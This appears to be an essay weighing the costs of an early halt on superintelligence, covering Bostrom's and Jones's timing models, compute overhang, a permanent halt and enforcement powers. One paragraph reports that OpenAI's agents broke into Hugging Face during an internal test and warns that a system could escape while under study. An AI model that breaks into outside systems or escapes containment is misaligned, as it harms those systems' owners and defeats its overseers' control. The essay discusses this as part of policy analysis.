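A halt of many years would postpone any benefits of superintelligence, whether it began early or late. People would lose more from an early halt than from a late one of the same length, because they would also go without improvements on today's AI. During a late halt, they could use AI as good as the best human experts. MIRI's draft would reduce this extra loss by leaving existing models in use and allowing specialised work such as drug discovery.

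Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, gives AI's "great benefits" as one reason for rejecting a pause. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have tried to weigh such benefits against the risk of extinction.

### Bostrom's surgery

About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. They would have 1,400 if superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

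(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the choice is between rushing and taking the time to do it properly, not between now and never. This answers the 97% figure well, but Bostrom also has a model in which people can wait.

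In that model, everyone has the same yearly chance of dying, m, which falls to m′ after a successful launch. Safety research reduces the extinction risk at a steady rate r. Waiting another year saves some people from extinction and lets others die of ordinary causes, and the two effects balance when the extinction risk has fallen to

(m − m′)/(m + r).

With m = 1/40, m′ = 1/1,400 and r ≈ 0.105 (a 10% fall each year), the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%. The waits below come from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

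| Yearly fall in extinction risk | Launch when the risk is | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Even with a starting risk of 95%, close to what MIRI's leaders believe, the best wait is 15.5 years if the risk falls by 10% a year. The halt MIRI proposes could last for decades.

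These results are less robust when safety research is slow. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, the best plan is to launch superintelligence immediately. If people also discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best plan is to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence is twice as good as well, the best plan is once more to launch immediately.

The model also overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive, though the rate among people alive today would rise as they aged. If safety improves by 10% a year, using 0.75% in the formula lowers the risk at which to launch from 19% to about 6%.

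By the same formula, people of different ages should disagree about when to launch superintelligence. Someone who expects to live five more years should favour launching at a 65% risk of extinction, while someone who expects to live sixty more should wait until the risk falls to 13%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

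Bostrom objects to an early halt mainly because it comes at the wrong time. He expects a burst of safety progress once researchers have the actual system to study, so he advises moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it. In some versions of his model, it is best to speed up development to reach that stage sooner.

This advice works only if the system is safe to study until launch. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. If a system can escape while researchers are studying it, a pause at that stage could come too late.

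Bostrom also accepts that medical progress could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, even without AGI, they would lose less by waiting 50 years than they would now by waiting ten. He thinks this scenario is more plausible if AGI is decades away, but the possibility still gives advocates of a halt a strong reason to protect medical AI.

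### Jones on money and long life

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs economic growth against the risk that AI kills everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Suppose each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The expected loss is 6 × 1%, or 6% of consumption, so using the AI is worthwhile. If the chance is 2%, the loss is 12%, and it is best to stop immediately. Jones made up both risks for illustration.

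As people get richer, each year of life becomes worth more to them, and at some point they should stop risking their lives to get richer still. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1 and the AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people should use it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a total extinction risk of one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a total risk of 4%.

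Jones's second model has a single gamble at the start. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% yearly growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or more, money can improve a year of life only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. That limit doesn't apply to extra years of life. Bostrom's high figures and most of Jones's therefore depend on AI greatly extending life. Someone who thinks γ is at least 2 and expects AI to make people rich but not long-lived should refuse a 10% risk of extinction.

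Jones compares using AI with never using it, though he notes that waiting for the risk to fall might be better. Houlden (2024) summarised Jones's model in a post for non-economists and added safety progress to it. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden reported that some pause is best for certain values of the model's parameters.

### Do future people count?

Bostrom's model in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* covers only people alive today. In the paper's online discussion, he wrote that he would not argue that limiting the model this way is the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered.

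Delay seems to sacrifice very little if we count future people. If humanity could last a million years, a ten-year delay uses up one hundred-thousandth of that time. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points and adds no other danger. But waiting leaves people exposed to pandemics and nuclear war. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent. Binder also found that people who care about their own survival should accept even more risk.

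In Jones's model, at γ = 2 with infinite consumption, giving the future almost full weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend life. But if AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. The increase assumes that people who turn down AI can never halve the death rate. A temporary halt would deny longer lives only to the generations that lived through it, so the 91% figure is not an argument against one.

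### A faster restart

If chips and algorithms improve during a halt, developers could make years of progress very quickly when it ends. This stored-up potential is called an overhang. In the 2023 debate on pausing, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would lead to a faster takeoff for this reason. She also thought alignment researchers would learn less during a pause because they need feedback from advanced models.

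Suppose that chips deliver 40% more computation per dollar each year. After a five-year halt, the same budget buys 5.4 times as much training compute, which is about how much frontier training compute now grows in one year. If algorithms also improve threefold each year, the combined gain is about 1,300-fold. Most of the overhang in this example comes from algorithms, so it would be much larger if the halt covered only large training runs. That is a good reason for MIRI's proposal to restrict research as well as training.

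Demand for AI also pays for much of the progress in AI chips, so a halt would slow that progress. wolajacy (2026), who opposes pausing, argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI advances through rising investment and Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips, and that a pause would leave only Moore's law. If so, companies would have far fewer new data centres ready when the halt ended. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models, though, so some of the demand would remain.

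If governments can enforce a cap for five years, they can probably also raise it in steps instead of removing it all at once. The overhang is therefore most dangerous if the halt collapses, because nobody would then control how fast scaling resumed.

Any halt faces this problem, which gets worse the longer the halt lasts. Starting early worsens it mainly because an early halt would probably last longer. A cap far below the frontier adds little to the problem by itself, because a 500-fold increase from MIRI's cap would only return new training runs to the scale of Grok 4.

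### Would it ever end?

Matthew Barnett warned in the same 2023 debate that a pause could become indefinite. wolajacy thinks a pause now would. On this view, investors are easily spooked, the present momentum would be hard to recover, and never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

Bostrom describes how a halt could last without anyone choosing to make it permanent. The people in charge are usually neither very old nor very ill, so waiting a few more decades suits them. By then, a new group is in charge and has the same reason to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but the worry is greater if one international body controls the timing.

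Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the risk low because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is so valuable. Grace sees no reason to make huge sacrifices to prevent later generations from making the decision, and thinks the stakes of over-regulating AI are "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulating it.

To see how likely a permanent halt would have to be, suppose that a halt cuts the chance of extinction from 30% to 10%. Count a future with aligned superintelligence as 1 and extinction as 0. If a future without superintelligence is also worth 0, the halt is worthwhile as long as the chance q that it never ends satisfies

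0.9 × (1 − q) > 0.7,

or q is below about 22%. If that future is worth 0.5, the limit rises to 50%. wolajacy's conclusion therefore needs a high chance of permanence, a very low opinion of life without superintelligence, or a halt that does little for safety.

Grace seems right that a permanent halt is unlikely. Societies have restricted human cloning for decades, but far fewer people want clones than want better AI. International deals also tend to fail, and a government that came to want superintelligence could withdraw from one. Stopping early might make a permanent halt slightly more likely, because fewer people would have seen what stronger AI can do for them.

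The objections also weaken one another. If a pause scared off investors for a generation, it would leave a smaller overhang, and if it soon collapsed, it would not be permanent.

### Power for the inspectors

Governments could abuse the powers needed to enforce a halt. Bostrom lists a drift towards totalitarianism among the ways a pause could backfire. He also worries that a national security exemption would move AI from companies to armies, reducing public oversight and raising the risk of a coup. A writer for the technology newsletter Stratechery, quoted in Reece (2026), finds the idea of a global regulator of intelligence so off-putting that they would rather take the chance on AI: "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well."

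MIRI's main answer is to keep the controls narrow and start them early, before inspectors have to monitor ordinary AI use as well as large clusters. If the controls started later, inspectors would also have to cover smaller machines. If progress cut the number of chips needed for the same training to a third each year, the draft's 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two after two years to keep catching that training.

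This is a good answer about chips but a weaker one about research, because officials who decide which AI research is too general to allow could use that power against a rival company or an inconvenient scientist. The restriction would directly affect few people, but they would include many of those best able to tell whether the officials were lying. Publishing the decisions and allowing court appeals would help, although a public ruling could reveal a dangerous method.

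Halting early makes the inspections less intrusive but probably makes them last longer. People who fear state power also have to consider what governments could do with the AI that a halt would prevent. A government with an obedient superintelligence would have much more power over its citizens than one with a register of data centres.

### If superintelligence isn't coming

Some people doubt that superintelligence is near, or that it would be as powerful as MIRI thinks. Vitalik describes a school that expects AI to keep improving without yet replacing everything humans do. Its members expect a change on the scale of the industrial revolution or the internet. If they are right, an early halt would give up benefits on that scale to prevent a disaster that was not imminent.

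MIRI replies that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Problem* that Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year. They would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is limited evidence about running a company or winning a war. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis this year. But these results make it hard to argue that AI can't surpass the best people in a field. The sceptics' better argument is that messy, real-world work will take much longer.

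Jones's figures can be used to estimate roughly how sure a sceptic must be to reject a halt. If better AI would raise growth from 2% to 3% a year, a ten-year halt would leave people about 10% poorer at the end than they would have been, and they would have lost a little more than half a year's income over the decade. If a year of life is worth six years of income, 40 remaining years are worth 240 years of income. The halt is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points, or by 1.5 points if incomes never catch up. Counting the lives that better medicine would have saved could raise these thresholds a lot. Even so, thinking that superintelligence is *probably* far off isn't enough to reject a halt.

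Sceptics of superintelligence would lose almost nothing from a ban on it alone for as long as they were right, but they have much more reason to oppose an early halt. An early halt could also make a later one harder to get. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too soon, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to stop again when stopping would help.
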